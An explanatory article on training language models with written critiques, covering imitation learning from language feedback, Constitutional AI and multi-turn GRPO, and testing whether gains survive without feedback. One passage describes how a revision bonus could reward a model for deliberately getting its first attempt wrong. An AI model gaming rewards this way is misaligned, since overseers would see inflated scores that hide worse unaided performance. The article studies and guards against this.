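# When language models trained with written feedback do well only with feedback

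## How written feedback enters training, and what dependence on it means

Large language models are programs that produce text in reply to a prompt. After training a model on large bodies of text, developers usually improve it further by showing it good answers to imitate or by scoring its answers. They can also use written feedback, in which a person or a second model reads an answer and writes what is wrong with it or how to improve it. Song, Chen and colleagues point out in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) that such a critique holds more information than a score and takes less work to produce than a complete solution.

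The critic that gives a model feedback during training is usually unavailable afterwards. This is a problem because the model may learn to repair its answers with guidance but, without it, answer much as it did before training. Its gain from training then depends on feedback, meaning that the gain is missing or much smaller when the prompt contains no feedback. The same can happen with hints, which are text, such as a strategy or part of a solution, that trainers add to a task before the model attempts it.

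This dependence matters because users, according to Song and colleagues, want a good output on the first try rather than a dialogue in which they have to correct the model. It also matters for oversight. *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) presents written feedback as a weak form of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise capable models with limited human effort. An overseer can improve the model by evaluating its outputs, without writing solutions. Much of that advantage is lost if someone has to keep criticising every answer after training. Dependence matters less when the feedback remains available in use, as a compiler's error messages do.

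### Policies, finetuning and rewards

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. The model can therefore be treated as a policy, written π(y | x), which gives the probability of answer y when the prompt is x.

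The same model, with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), has one distribution of answers when the prompt contains only a task and another when the prompt also contains an earlier answer and a critique. With the critique in the prompt, the model acts as a feedback-conditioned policy. Training can greatly change its behaviour under one kind of prompt while hardly changing it under the other.

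Supervised finetuning uses pairs of a prompt and a target answer, and adjusts the weights to make the target more probable given the prompt. In reinforcement learning, which needs no target, the model samples its own answers, a checker or a judge gives each one a reward, and the update makes high-reward answers more probable. For a program, the reward may be 1 if it passes its tests and 0 if it fails.

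Much of the recent work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same task. Suppose a model writes four programs and only one passes. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. GRPO subtracts the mean, so the passing program scores +0.75 and each failing program −0.25, and the update shifts probability towards the passing program and away from the others. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here about 0.43, which makes the scores roughly +1.73 and −0.58. If all four programs fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Written feedback is most attractive in this situation because it may turn a failing program into a passing one.

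### One program and two training pairs

Chen and colleagues give a small example. The task is to write a Python function that returns the sum of the three lowest positive numbers in a list. In slightly altered form, the model's first attempt, meaning its answer to the task alone, looks like this:

```python
def three_lowest(numbers):
    numbers.sort()
    return sum(numbers[:3])
```

The program gives the right result on the list that the task offers as an illustration, which contains only positive numbers. On the list −5, 0, 2, 3, 4 it returns −3, where the correct result is 9. The critique explains that the code adds up the three smallest numbers of any sign, and that it needs to ignore zero and negative numbers. The revision, the answer that follows the critique, inserts one line before the sorting:

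```python
    numbers = [n for n in numbers if n > 0]
```

Trainers can build two different pairs from this episode, with the same target in both.

| Prompt | Target | Skill that the pair trains |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Revision | Solving the task unaided |
| Task, first attempt and critique | Revision | Repairing an answer with the help of a critique |

When the prompt contains only the task, the critique is used before finetuning to help produce a better program, and the model learns to write that program without seeing the critique. When the prompt also includes the critique, the model can rely on it. The remark about negative numbers nearly spells out the missing line, and nothing in the training pair requires the model to work out for itself what the word "positive" rules out.

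Chen and colleagues used both pairs, each to train a separate copy of one model. One copy learned to repair programs, and the other learned to go straight from task to revision. They were extending imitation learning from language feedback, which Scheurer and colleagues introduced in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) and developed in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023). A survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), identifies whether to keep the critique in the training prompt as a central question for the field. The early studies left it out. Some later ones kept it so that models would learn how a criticism maps onto a correction, but models trained this way may also follow mistaken critiques.

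Reinforcement learning offers the same choice in another form. Song and colleagues distinguish two objectives. Write x₀ for the task, y₀ for the first attempt, c₀ for the critique, y₁ for the revision, R for the reward and E for an average over tasks and sampled answers. With one round of feedback the objectives are:

- single-turn: J₁ = E[R(x₀, y₀)]
- multi-turn: J₂ = E[R(x₀, y₀) + R(x₀, y₁)]

When a model receives no feedback, the user gets its single-turn performance. If a policy's first attempts succeed 30% of the time and its revisions succeed 50% of the time, its J₂ is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. If training then improves only the revisions, raising their success rate to 90%, J₂ rises to 1.2 while J₁ stays at 0.3. An engineer who watched only the multi-turn reward would think the run had succeeded.

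### Three things that dependence can mean

The word can cover three different outcomes, and each calls for its own evidence.

The mildest form of dependence is missing carry-over, in which revisions improve but first attempts stay the same. Song and colleagues report a clear but small example. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on competition mathematics with GRPO and the multi-turn objective, while a much larger model wrote the critiques. On AIME24, a set of thirty problems from an American school competition, accuracy after feedback rose from 4.2% to 14.2%, or from about one solved problem to about four. First-attempt accuracy was 2.5% both before and after training. Establishing missing carry-over requires scores from before and after training, both with and without feedback.

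Models trained with feedback do not always depend on it. The same kind of training on a puzzle about distances in a grid of zeros and ones raised first-attempt success from 0.1% to 95%. *MM-ReCoder* (2026), which trains a model over two turns to write code that reproduces a chart, also reports better first attempts. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues rewarded only the second of two attempts, and both improved.

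A more serious outcome is that training makes first attempts worse. This can happen when the reward counts only the revision, because a worse first attempt is not penalized. The evidence has to be a first-attempt score that falls below the model's score before training by more than chance would explain. The coding results of Kumar and colleagues show how a small fall could mislead. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, their training raised second-attempt accuracy from 56.7% to 64.6%, while first-attempt accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of two problems.

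Finally, the reward may encourage a wrong first attempt. Suppose that each correct attempt earns one point and that trainers, to encourage revision, add a bonus of twice the improvement between attempts. A model that is right both times scores 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, while a model that is wrong and then right scores 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. The second model scores higher whenever the multiplier is above 1, and if training credits the whole sum to the first attempt, it will push the model towards getting that attempt wrong. Kumar and colleagues use a bonus like this but credit it only to the second attempt, so a wrong first attempt gains nothing from it.

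Careful weighting of rewards can also remove the incentive to start with a wrong answer. Abbasloo and Cheng train a model to answer, to argue against its own answer, and then to rule on the argument and answer again. They point out that rewarding only the final answer treats every route to it alike, including one that discards a correct answer and then recovers it. Their own reward gives 1 for a correct first answer, 0.4 for a correct ruling and 1 for a correct final answer, but the final answer counts double if both the first answer and the opposing one were wrong. A model that is right throughout therefore gets 2.4, which is also the most it can get after a wrong first answer. Because recovery is never certain, starting wrong has a lower expected reward.

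A drop in first-attempt scores does not by itself show this kind of dependence, because training might have damaged first attempts as a side effect. Researchers must also trace the drop to the reward, most directly by repeating the training without the bonus and checking whether first-attempt scores recover.

### The test with and without feedback

A test that can distinguish these outcomes needs three models: an untrained one, one trained without feedback and one trained with it. The two trained models should start from the same weights and see the same tasks. Each model then answers new tasks twice, once without help and once with feedback on its first attempt. The scores in this table are invented, and the last three rows show three possible results of training with feedback.

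| Model (all scores invented) | First attempts correct | Correct after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30% | 45% |
| Trained without feedback | 44% | 56% |
| Trained with feedback, outcome A | 31% | 75% |
| Trained with feedback, outcome B | 44% | 75% |
| Trained with feedback, outcome C | 20% | 75% |

All three outcomes have the same score after feedback, so readers of a paper that reported only that score could not tell them apart. In outcome A, the model gained 30 points with feedback but only one point without it, so almost nothing carried over. In outcome B, it gained 14 points without feedback, nearly half its gain with feedback. The model trained without feedback did equally well unaided, so the critiques added nothing to what the reward alone would have taught. In outcome C, first attempts scored ten points below the untrained model. The table doesn't show why, but if a second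 training run without any bonus for improvement brought first attempts back to about 30%, the bonus would be the likely cause.

The gap between the two columns is a poor measure of dependence. The untrained model already has a gap of 15 points because feedback helps it. In outcome B the gap is 31 points, even though the model's first attempts improved a good deal.

The conclusion from real results also depends on which row they are compared with. Song and colleagues conclude that multi-turn GRPO yields little gain on the first turn. On Knights and Knaves, a puzzle about who is lying, their model's first attempts improved greatly, from 5.8% before training to 35.2%. But GRPO on single attempts, without feedback, reached 37.3%, so the feedback had contributed nothing to unaided performance. For this puzzle, their conclusion holds only in comparison with the model trained without feedback. Their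 tables of final scores omit how that model does after revising its answers.

That cell should be measured too, because a better solver may not be a better reviser. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning on single attempts often repeated their first answer when asked to try again. Kumar and colleagues reported results for all six cells on MATH, a collection of competition problems, but their second attempts followed only a general request to look for errors, with no critique.

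| Model on MATH | First attempts correct | Second attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| Trained on single attempts | 61.8% | 59.4% |
| Trained on two attempts | 60.0% | 64.4% |

Compared with training on single attempts, training on two attempts lowered first-attempt scores by 1.8 points and raised second-attempt scores by five. First-attempt scores were still 7.4 points higher than the untrained model's. A reader who saw only the two trained models might wrongly conclude that training on two attempts had made first attempts worse than they were before training.

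A model may also improve on a second attempt without feedback. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, measured this with thirteen open models. On olympiad mathematics, up to ten attempts with the best available critic added an average of 36.9 points to first-attempt accuracy. Retries without a critic added 20.7 points, more than half as much. The with-feedback column therefore needs to be compared with a column for plain retries, and both need the same stopping rule. In this experiment, an episode ended once a checker accepted the answer, so a retry could never replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The untrained model in the MATH table could keep revising after a correct answer, and it lost 11 points by overwriting correct answers.

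Another control gives the model critiques written for other programs. When Chen and colleagues did this, the share of tasks on which at least one of ten repairs passed fell from 13.8% to 4.0%, which is good evidence that the model was using what the critiques said.

None of these controls can replace the unaided score. Cupiał and colleagues found that skill at first attempts and skill at using feedback are separate. On three of their four task sets, GPT-OSS-120B started ahead of Gemma4-31B, but Gemma usually gained much more from feedback and finished ahead.

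The comparison between testing with and without feedback predates this work on language models. In *Is Feedback All You Need?*, McCallum, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to steer an agent through simple grid worlds, with automatic comments on its moves. At test time, they either supplied real comments or replaced them with a constant placeholder. In most cases, comments during training were enough, but in some the benefit appeared only when comments were also supplied at test time. The placeholder was necessary because their network required an input in that position. A language model does not need one, so it can be tested without feedback by giving it only the task, as a user would pose it.

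## Imitation learning from language feedback: the work of Scheurer and colleagues

Scheurer and colleagues trained and tested their models with only the task in the prompt. Their method, imitation learning from language feedback (ILF), uses critiques to produce better target answers, then discards the critiques. The experiments date from 2022 and 2023 and mostly used GPT-3, a model from 2020, so the scores are outdated. The design is still in use, and work from 2026 includes finetuning on correct revisions as a baseline.

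### From a first attempt to a training pair

The algorithm in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* has five steps:

1. A model answers a task, such as summarizing a forum post.
2. A person reads the answer and writes feedback on it.
3. A revising model, which may be the same model, receives the task, the first attempt and the feedback, and writes several revisions.
4. A scoring function selects the revision that best incorporates the feedback.
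5. Trainers finetune the original model to produce that revision when given only the task.

The finetuned model can then write first attempts for another round.

The third step needs a model that can carry out a correction. Scheurer and colleagues tested this with an artificial task that required a model to delete up to three named offensive words from a sentence and leave the rest alone. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters (weights), produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time. The next largest, with 6.7 billion, did so 8.2% of the time. They used only the largest models after that.

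The fourth step changed between the two studies. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, the revising model wrote twenty revisions. A second program turned the feedback and each revision into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and the researchers kept the revision closest to the feedback. This worked when they wrote the feedback themselves and often described what a better summary would contain. With the more varied feedback of hired annotators, the method did no better than choosing at random. In the 2023 study, the researchers therefore asked a language model whether each of five revisions incorporated the feedback, and kept the one with the highest probability of a "Yes", averaged over five wordings of the question. Evaluators preferred the model's choice to a random one only 56% of the time, compared with 65% for the longest revision.

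### The derivation and its assumption

The 2023 study derives these steps from a target distribution p*, which gives better answers a higher probability. Write x for the task, y₁ for an answer, R for its quality and β for a number that sets how strongly p* favours the best answers:

- p*(y₁ | x) ∝ exp(β R(x, y₁))

Training should bring the policy π close to p*. The derivation measures the distance between them by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p* log(p*/π) over all answers, which is zero when the two distributions agree. Since p* does not depend on the model's weights, minimizing the divergence is the same as maximizing this sum, averaged over tasks:

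- Σ p*(y₁ | x) log π(y₁ | x)

This is supervised finetuning in which better answers count for more. But nobody can add up every possible summary, or sample from p* directly. The researchers instead sample from a proposal distribution q, which describes what comes out of the first three steps of the algorithm. Write y₀ for the first attempt, c for the critique, h for the probability that a person writes that critique, and ρ for the revising model:

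- q(y₁ | x) = Σ π(y₀ | x) h(c | x, y₀) ρ(y₁ | x, y₀, c), summed over all first attempts and critiques

Because q produces some answers more often than p* would, each sampled revision needs an importance weight, p*(y₁ | x) / q(y₁ | x). Suppose two revisions are equally good but q produces one of them ten times as often. The rarer one gets ten times the weight, so over many samples the two have equal influence.

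Running the procedure produces a sample from q, but calculating the probability of a particular revision is impractical because it would mean summing over every critique a person might have written. Scheurer and colleagues therefore assume that q is constant across the sampled revisions, on the grounds that high-quality human feedback makes them all equally good. The journal version, *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024), assumes only that q is "relatively constant".

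With q constant, the weights depend only on quality. Each is exp(βR) divided by the sum of exp(βR) over that task's revisions. If three revisions have qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, then β = 1 gives them weights of about 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24, and β = 10 gives about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002. As β grows without limit, the weight of the best revision approaches 1 and the objective becomes log π(y₁ | x) for that revision, which is the fifth step.

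The justification for the assumption is weak. Two revisions can be equally good while one is far more probable than the other, for example because it contains phrases the revising model uses often. Without the correction for q, the finetuned model learns those tendencies along with the improvements. The derivation gives a reason to finetune on good revisions, but it does not guarantee that the model will approach p*.

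The policy in the objective, π(y₁ | x), is not conditioned on the critique, so the training is aimed at first attempts. The critique affects which revisions q produces and how they are scored. The researchers found it easier to judge quality with the feedback in view, so they replaced R(x, y₁) with the judge's probability that the revision incorporates the feedback. A revision that repeats a claim from the critique can therefore score well even when nothing in the task supports the claim.

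### The summarization studies

For the 2022 study, Scheurer and colleagues wrote feedback on summaries of 100 Reddit posts by InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. InstructGPT also wrote the revised summaries. The researchers then finetuned the original GPT-3, because OpenAI did not yet offer finetuning for InstructGPT. They compared the finetuned model's summaries of 100 new posts with summaries by humans, counting ties as half a win.

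| Model (2022) | Win rate against human summaries |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 19.0% |
| InstructGPT | 35.0% |
| GPT-3 finetuned on InstructGPT's first attempts | 44.0% |
| GPT-3 finetuned on selected revisions | 51.0% |

Imitating InstructGPT's uncorrected summaries accounts for 25 of the 32 points between the first row and the last. The revisions account for the other seven, but the standard error on each of the last two rows is about five points. In a direct comparison based on evaluators' rankings, the model trained on revisions beat the other finetuned model 57% of the time, also with a standard error of five points. This result is encouraging but could be due to chance.

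The 2023 study was much larger. Hired annotators wrote feedback on 5,000 summaries, naming the most important shortcoming of each. The test covered 698 posts, and the standard errors fell below two points.

| Model (2023, 5,000 examples) | Win rate against human summaries |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 finetuned on first attempts | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 finetuned on human summaries | 28.9% |
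| GPT-3 finetuned on selected revisions | 31.3% |

The models in 2023 were compared with better human summaries, so the drop from 51.0% to 31.3% does not mean that the method had become worse. In 2022, the human summaries were those Reddit users had attached to their own posts. In 2023, annotators wrote an ideal summary of each post, and evaluators preferred these to the Reddit users' summaries 72% of the time. The evaluators also differed, since the researchers judged the summaries themselves in 2022 and hired people to do it in 2023.

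Comparisons within each study are safer than comparisons between studies, but they agree only in part. With 100 examples, the 2023 model trained on revisions did no better than the one trained on first attempts. Both won 19.6% of the time, less often than InstructGPT without any finetuning. With 5,000 examples, the model trained on revisions beat the one trained on first attempts by four points. Training on revisions also worked slightly better than training on human summaries, although evaluators rated the human summaries more highly. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 could imitate the revisions more closely because they were nearer to the text it already tended to produce.

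The best result in the 2023 study, a win rate of 50.8%, came from adding a selection step. The finetuned model wrote 64 summaries of each post, and a reward model, trained on annotators' choices between pairs of summaries, picked one. In this separate evaluation, the finetuned model won 36.0% of the time on its own, and InstructGPT with the same selection step won 45.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from selection. The system needs no written feedback in use, but it needs the reward model and 64 attempts, so 50.8% does not measure single-turn performance.

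The separate evaluation also included a model that learned to critique a given summary and then revise it. It won 26.1% of the time, about ten points less than the model trained on revisions alone. Scheurer and colleagues attribute the gap to the greater difficulty of writing both texts.

Scheurer and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure. A model that went through three rounds of 100 examples each did no better than one trained on 300 examples from the first round. When they pooled the examples from all three rounds and trained a fresh model on them, it beat the first-round model 55.6% of the time. They suspect that the model trained in stages had forgotten some of what it learned earlier. But with two rounds, pooling brought no benefit.

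### Programs and the journal version

Chen and colleagues replaced the weak judge with unit tests, short checks that a program must pass. They used CodeGen-Mono, a code model with 6.1 billion parameters, and a collection of 974 Python tasks for beginners. They asked people to help only with tasks that the model had failed in all thirty attempts. For each task, an annotator chose a failed program that looked easy to fix, explained what was wrong and wrote a corrected version.

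Examples from 44 tasks trained a separate copy of the model to repair programs from feedback. It then worked on 128 other tasks and produced at least one passing program for 61% of them. This gave 78 training pairs of task and repaired program, with which Chen and colleagues finetuned the original model. On 100 test tasks, with no feedback in the prompt, they measured how often a single program passed:

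| CodeGen-Mono | Programs that passed |
|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 26% |
| Finetuned on the collection's own solutions | 22% |
| Finetuned on repairs by InstructGPT, using its own feedback | 19% or 25%, depending on the prompt |
| Finetuned on human repairs | 33% |
| Finetuned on the repair model's programs (ILF) | 36% |

This is good evidence that a model can learn something from feedback that improves its first attempts. Without feedback at test time, the model scored ten points higher after training on solutions to tasks it had failed thirty times. The three-point lead over human repairs is less certain, given the size of the test.

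The poor result for the collection's own solutions resembles the finding about human summaries. CodeGen-Mono gave a very low probability to more of these solutions than of the revisions, and Chen and colleagues think this made the solutions harder to learn from. A revision usually keeps most of the first attempt, so the model has less to change. Feedback quality also mattered. InstructGPT's critiques were sometimes irrelevant or praised a program that did not work.

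The journal version combines the work on code and summaries and reports the same main results. Its abstract gives the improvement on code as a rise from 22% to 36%, measured from the model finetuned on the collection's solutions. Measured from the model before any finetuning, the rise is from 26% to 36%. The authors also tried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as revising models and concluded that a capable model often needs no special training in repair, only a suitable prompt.

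### Critiques written by the model itself

Human feedback was the expensive part of ILF. For the code study, annotators took 27 minutes on average to write one critique and the corrected code. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used the same basic design but had a model write the critiques. They wanted to train an assistant to decline harmful requests and explain why, without having people label harmful answers.

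Bai and colleagues began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it about 183,000 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. They then told the model to criticize each answer according to one of sixteen written principles, chosen at random, and then to rewrite it. The model repeated these two steps four times per prompt. They finetuned a pretrained model on the prompts and all the revisions, without the critiques, and mixed in ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful. Unlike ILF, this stage has no selection step.

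The finetuned model answered without any critique, and crowdworkers found it less harmful than the helpful-only model. It was still more harmful than a model trained on human judgements of harm. A second stage of reinforcement learning reduced the harm further.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the critiques were necessary. They had models rewrite their answers without critiquing them first, and scored the results for harmlessness. Small models did better with critiques, but for large models the difference was negligible. Even the largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated. The instruction to remove harmful content was apparently enough to produce most of the improvement.

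### What leaving out the feedback can and cannot do

Because the training prompt leaves out the critique, the finetuned model cannot learn to rely on it, but the target may still contain information from the critique. The annotators in the 2023 study could see which section of Reddit a post came from, while the finetuning prompt contained only the title and the text. For example, a post about a dispute with a landlord might appear in a section for legal questions from Canada. The annotator writes that the summary should mention Canada, and the revision does so. If neither the title nor the text names the country, the finetuned model can only learn how often posts like this come from Canada, and it learns to name a country when it has no way of knowing which. If such posts come equally often from four countries, it will be right a quarter of the time without feedback, while a model that reads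 the feedback will be right every time.

Finetuning on unselected revisions can at best make π equal to q, which is an average over all the critiques a person might write. The model cannot identify which of those critiques applies to a given case.

Under the 2023 annotator instructions, any claim missing from the post counted as an error, which guarded against outside information. Such information could also enter in the code study. Each task had three unit tests, but the prompt showed only one, so a critique could reveal a requirement that appeared only in the other two. None of these studies measured how often such information got into the revisions.

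Much feedback does not have this problem, because it points to something the model could have worked out. The critique about the three lowest positive numbers stated what the word "positive" already implied. The principles in *Constitutional AI* are general rules that apply to many prompts, so a model can learn them through finetuning. But if feedback contains a fact about one particular case that the model does not already know and the task does not include, training on other cases will not supply it.

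One of the comparisons in the 2023 study gives a rough idea of how much the revisions owed to feedback. Evaluators compared several kinds of revision with the first attempts:

| Revision (2023) | Preferred to the first attempt | Fixed the main fault named in the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Written without feedback | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Written with feedback | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Written with feedback, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |

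Compared with an even result of 50%, asking for a better summary without feedback gained 9.4 points, and adding the feedback gained another 4.5. About two thirds of the improvement in an ordinary revision was therefore available without feedback. The model fixed the main fault in almost a third of cases without being told what it was. These improvements need only the task and a second try, so no missing information prevents the model from learning to make them on the first try.

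But the result depends on the feedback. In the 2022 study, the researchers wrote detailed feedback themselves. Revisions made without it were no better than first attempts, at 50.3%, while revisions made with it reached 60.5%.

These figures describe the training targets. Scheurer and colleagues compared revisions with first attempts and human summaries as training data, but they did not finetune a copy of the model on revisions written without feedback, which they needed to do to isolate what feedback contributed to the finetuned model. The four-point advantage over first attempts may therefore come as much from having a second draft as from the feedback. Bai and colleagues compared revisions written with and without critiques, but also did not report finetuning separate models on them.

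### Who raised the concern about dependence

The 2022 study contrasts its approach, which "does not require human intervention at test time", with systems that use feedback to correct a model's mistakes at test time. An appendix to the 2023 study makes the same point. Chen and colleagues write that ILF does not need "the same feedback at test time" and present this as a convenience for users. The journal version repeats the claim.

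Neither summarization study tests whether a model has come to depend on feedback, and neither mentions this concern. The main texts of the two papers by Chen and colleagues don't mention it either. Both summarization studies did measure unaided performance, which is the most important part of such a test. But they didn't give the finetuned models feedback on their new answers, so the results don't show how much larger the gain would have been with help.

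*Imitation Learning from Language Feedback*, a 2023 forum post that introduces that year's two papers, does not raise the worry either, and nobody in the comments asks how a model trained with feedback will do without it. The post discusses a different kind of reliance on people: ILF needs new human feedback for every output that trainers want to refine, whereas a reward model can go on scoring answers once people have trained it. One commenter asks whether selecting too hard for revisions that incorporate the feedback would produce nonsense, and whether models could write the feedback themselves.

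McCallum and colleagues did address the question in 2023, when they tested their small grid-world networks with and without comments. Song and colleagues made it a central concern for language models in 2026. They used reinforcement learning in which the model sees the critique during training and earns rewards for its revisions, so their method lacked the safeguard built into ILF.

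## Why rewarding revisions can leave first attempts unchanged

Song and colleagues reward a model for its revisions as well as its first attempts. Part of each update therefore trains the model to respond to a prompt that contains the critique, which users will not supply.

### What each part of the update changes

As before, x₀ is the task, y₀ the first attempt and y₁ the revision. The longer prompt x₁ joins the task, the first attempt and the critique, and r₀ and r₁ are the rewards for y₀ and y₁. The single-turn objective is J₁ = E[r₀], and the two-turn objective is J₂ = E[r₀ + r₁]. Each further turn would add its own reward to the sum. Song and colleagues point out that J₂ does not isolate the role of feedback. If the critic sent meaningless text, J₂ would still be well defined, and a model could increase it while ignoring the critic.

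Training raises an objective by following its gradient, the direction of change in the weights that increases it fastest. The two gradients are:

- ∇J₁ = E[r₀ ∇log π(y₀ | x₀)]
- ∇J₂ = E[(r₀ + r₁) ∇log π(y₀ | x₀)] + E[r₁ ∇log π(y₁ | x₁)]

The expression ∇log π(y | x) is the direction that makes y more probable as a reply to x, and the reward multiplying it sets the size of the step. The critic adds no term because its weights stay fixed. In ∇J₂, the first term changes first attempts and the second changes revisions. The second term leaves out r₀ because the revision comes after r₀ is determined and cannot affect it.

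The reward for the revision does appear in the first term, but there it reinforces y₀, the answer the model gave before the critique. Suppose four first attempts at a task all fail and one of the four revisions passes. The total rewards are 0, 1, 0 and 0. GRPO subtracts their mean, so the failed attempt that came before the successful revision scores +0.75, and the other three score −0.25. The update makes that wrong answer more probable and the other three less probable. Nothing in the first term makes the corrected answer more probable when the model sees only the task.

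The second term contains what the model learns from writing the corrected answer, and it can affect first attempts only because the same weights produce both first attempts and revisions. If a separate model wrote the revisions, the second term would leave first attempts unchanged. With a single model, an adjustment that makes y₁ more probable after x₁ also shifts the probabilities after x₀, by an amount that depends on what the model has learned. Learning to check each step of a calculation should help with both prompts, but learning to copy a correction out of a critique helps only when the prompt includes a critique.

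Critiques can reveal most or all of the answer. Song and colleagues print a training exchange in which the model is asked for the shortest path through a grid with blocked cells and wrongly answers that no path exists. The critique lists every cell on a valid path, and the model converts the list into the moves right, down, down, down. In another exchange, the model makes a mistake in the last addition of a competition problem, and the critique gives the correct sum, which is also the final answer. In both cases, the revision earns full reward whether the model worked out the answer or took it from the critique.

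### Good revisions make good first attempts less valuable

Unless they state otherwise, Song and colleagues end an episode as soon as an answer is correct. This rule weakens the incentive to improve first attempts, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. The calculation is not in their paper. Let p₀ be the probability that the first attempt succeeds, and p₁ the probability that the revision succeeds after a failed first attempt. The expected total reward is:

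- p₀ + (1 − p₀) p₁

An increase in p₀ raises this total by 1 − p₁ times that increase. If revisions succeed half the time, raising first-attempt success by ten percentage points adds 0.05 to the expected reward. If they succeed 90% of the time, the same improvement adds only 0.01. Under the single-turn objective, it always adds 0.10. So as training improves the revisions, improving first attempts adds less to the reward.

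If two of the eight first attempts in a group are right and the model repairs the other six with the critic's help, every episode has a total reward of 1. Every first attempt then gets a GRPO score of zero, so the update doesn't favour the two correct ones. Single-turn GRPO would have given those two +0.75 each and the others −0.25. All six repairs succeed less than 2% of the time when p₁ is 0.5, but 53% of the time when p₁ is 0.9.

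The discount and the stopping rule both change the size of the effect, and the stopping rule changes it more. Song and colleagues' algorithm multiplies the reward for the revision by a discount γ when it credits the first attempt, so the value of a better first attempt is 1 − γp₁. Their list of settings gives no value for γ. If γ and p₁ were both 0.9, the value would be 0.19, nearly double the 0.1 it would be without a discount. The stopping rule matters because if the model always wrote a revision, a correct first attempt would earn one point and usually lead to a second. The value of raising p₀ would then be 1 + q − p₁, where q is the probability that a correct answer stays correct in revision. This is at least 1 whenever q is at least as high as p₁.

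A worse first attempt does not increase the total reward in any of these cases. The calculation predicts that first attempts will improve slowly where revisions are very reliable, and it gives no reason to expect them to get worse.

### Single-turn and multi-turn training compared

Song and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on each objective and then tested its first attempts. In the multi-turn runs, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters wrote the critiques. Its instructions were to identify mistakes and give concrete hints in under 200 words. The researchers generated 20,000 puzzles of each kind and kept 200 for testing. For mathematics, they trained on one of two collections of problems, DAPO or the generally harder DeepMath. Their main results give the scores for first attempts, and an appendix gives the scores after feedback:

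| Percentage correct | First attempts, untrained | First attempts, single-turn GRPO | First attempts, multi-turn GRPO | After feedback, untrained | After feedback, multi-turn GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 11.9 | 63.6 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 3.4 | 83.6 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 0.1 | 97.8 |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 58.3 | 69.2 |
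| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 58.3 | 74.1 |
| AIME24, trained on DAPO | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 14.2 |
| AIME24, trained on DeepMath | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 13.3 |

Except on Binary Matrix, the two kinds of training led to similar first attempts. The difference on Knights and Knaves was about four puzzles out of 200, which could easily be chance. On two creative writing tests scored from 1 to 10, single-turn training did better on LitBench (6.83 against 6.41) and multi-turn training did better on WritingBench (6.29 against 5.92). The critiques therefore added little or nothing to what the model learned about first attempts from rewards alone. Song and colleagues conclude that putting feedback in the prompt is not enough for a model to internalize it. Their two remedies, meant to help it do so, are to train the unaided model on its corrected answers or to train it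 to predict the critique.

This is a mild form of dependence. In most rows, first attempts improved a good deal, but no more than they would have if the model had trained without a critic. First attempts failed to improve at all only on AIME24 after training on DAPO.

The tasks also differ in how much training raised the share of failed first attempts that the model repaired after feedback. The table gives this repair rate if a problem solved at the first attempt still counts as solved after feedback, as the stopping rule implies. On Shortest Path, the rate rose from zero before training to 73% after it. On MATH500, with training on DAPO, it rose only from 33% to 35%. If it had stayed at 33%, the better first attempts alone would have raised the score after feedback from 58.3% to about 68%, close to the 69.2% that the model reached. The problems that the model still failed at the first attempt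 after training were probably harder, so it may have become better at repair than these rates suggest. Still, the usual description of multi-turn training, in which revisions improve and first attempts lag behind, fits Shortest Path much better than it fits MATH500.

Shortest Path may be a more extreme case than its scores suggest. Song and colleagues observed that under single-turn GRPO the model got stuck answering "infeasible" to every puzzle. If so, its score of 38.5% is the share of test puzzles that have no path. The multi-turn model scored 38.4% on first attempts, so it probably gave the same answer to nearly every puzzle, although the paper does not report this. It would then have learned nothing about finding paths on its first attempt, while still solving most of the puzzles that have one when it revised with a critic pointing out the open cells. The calculation above would explain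 why it kept answering "infeasible" first. With 73% of failures repaired, a better first attempt added only about a quarter as much reward as it would under the single-turn objective.

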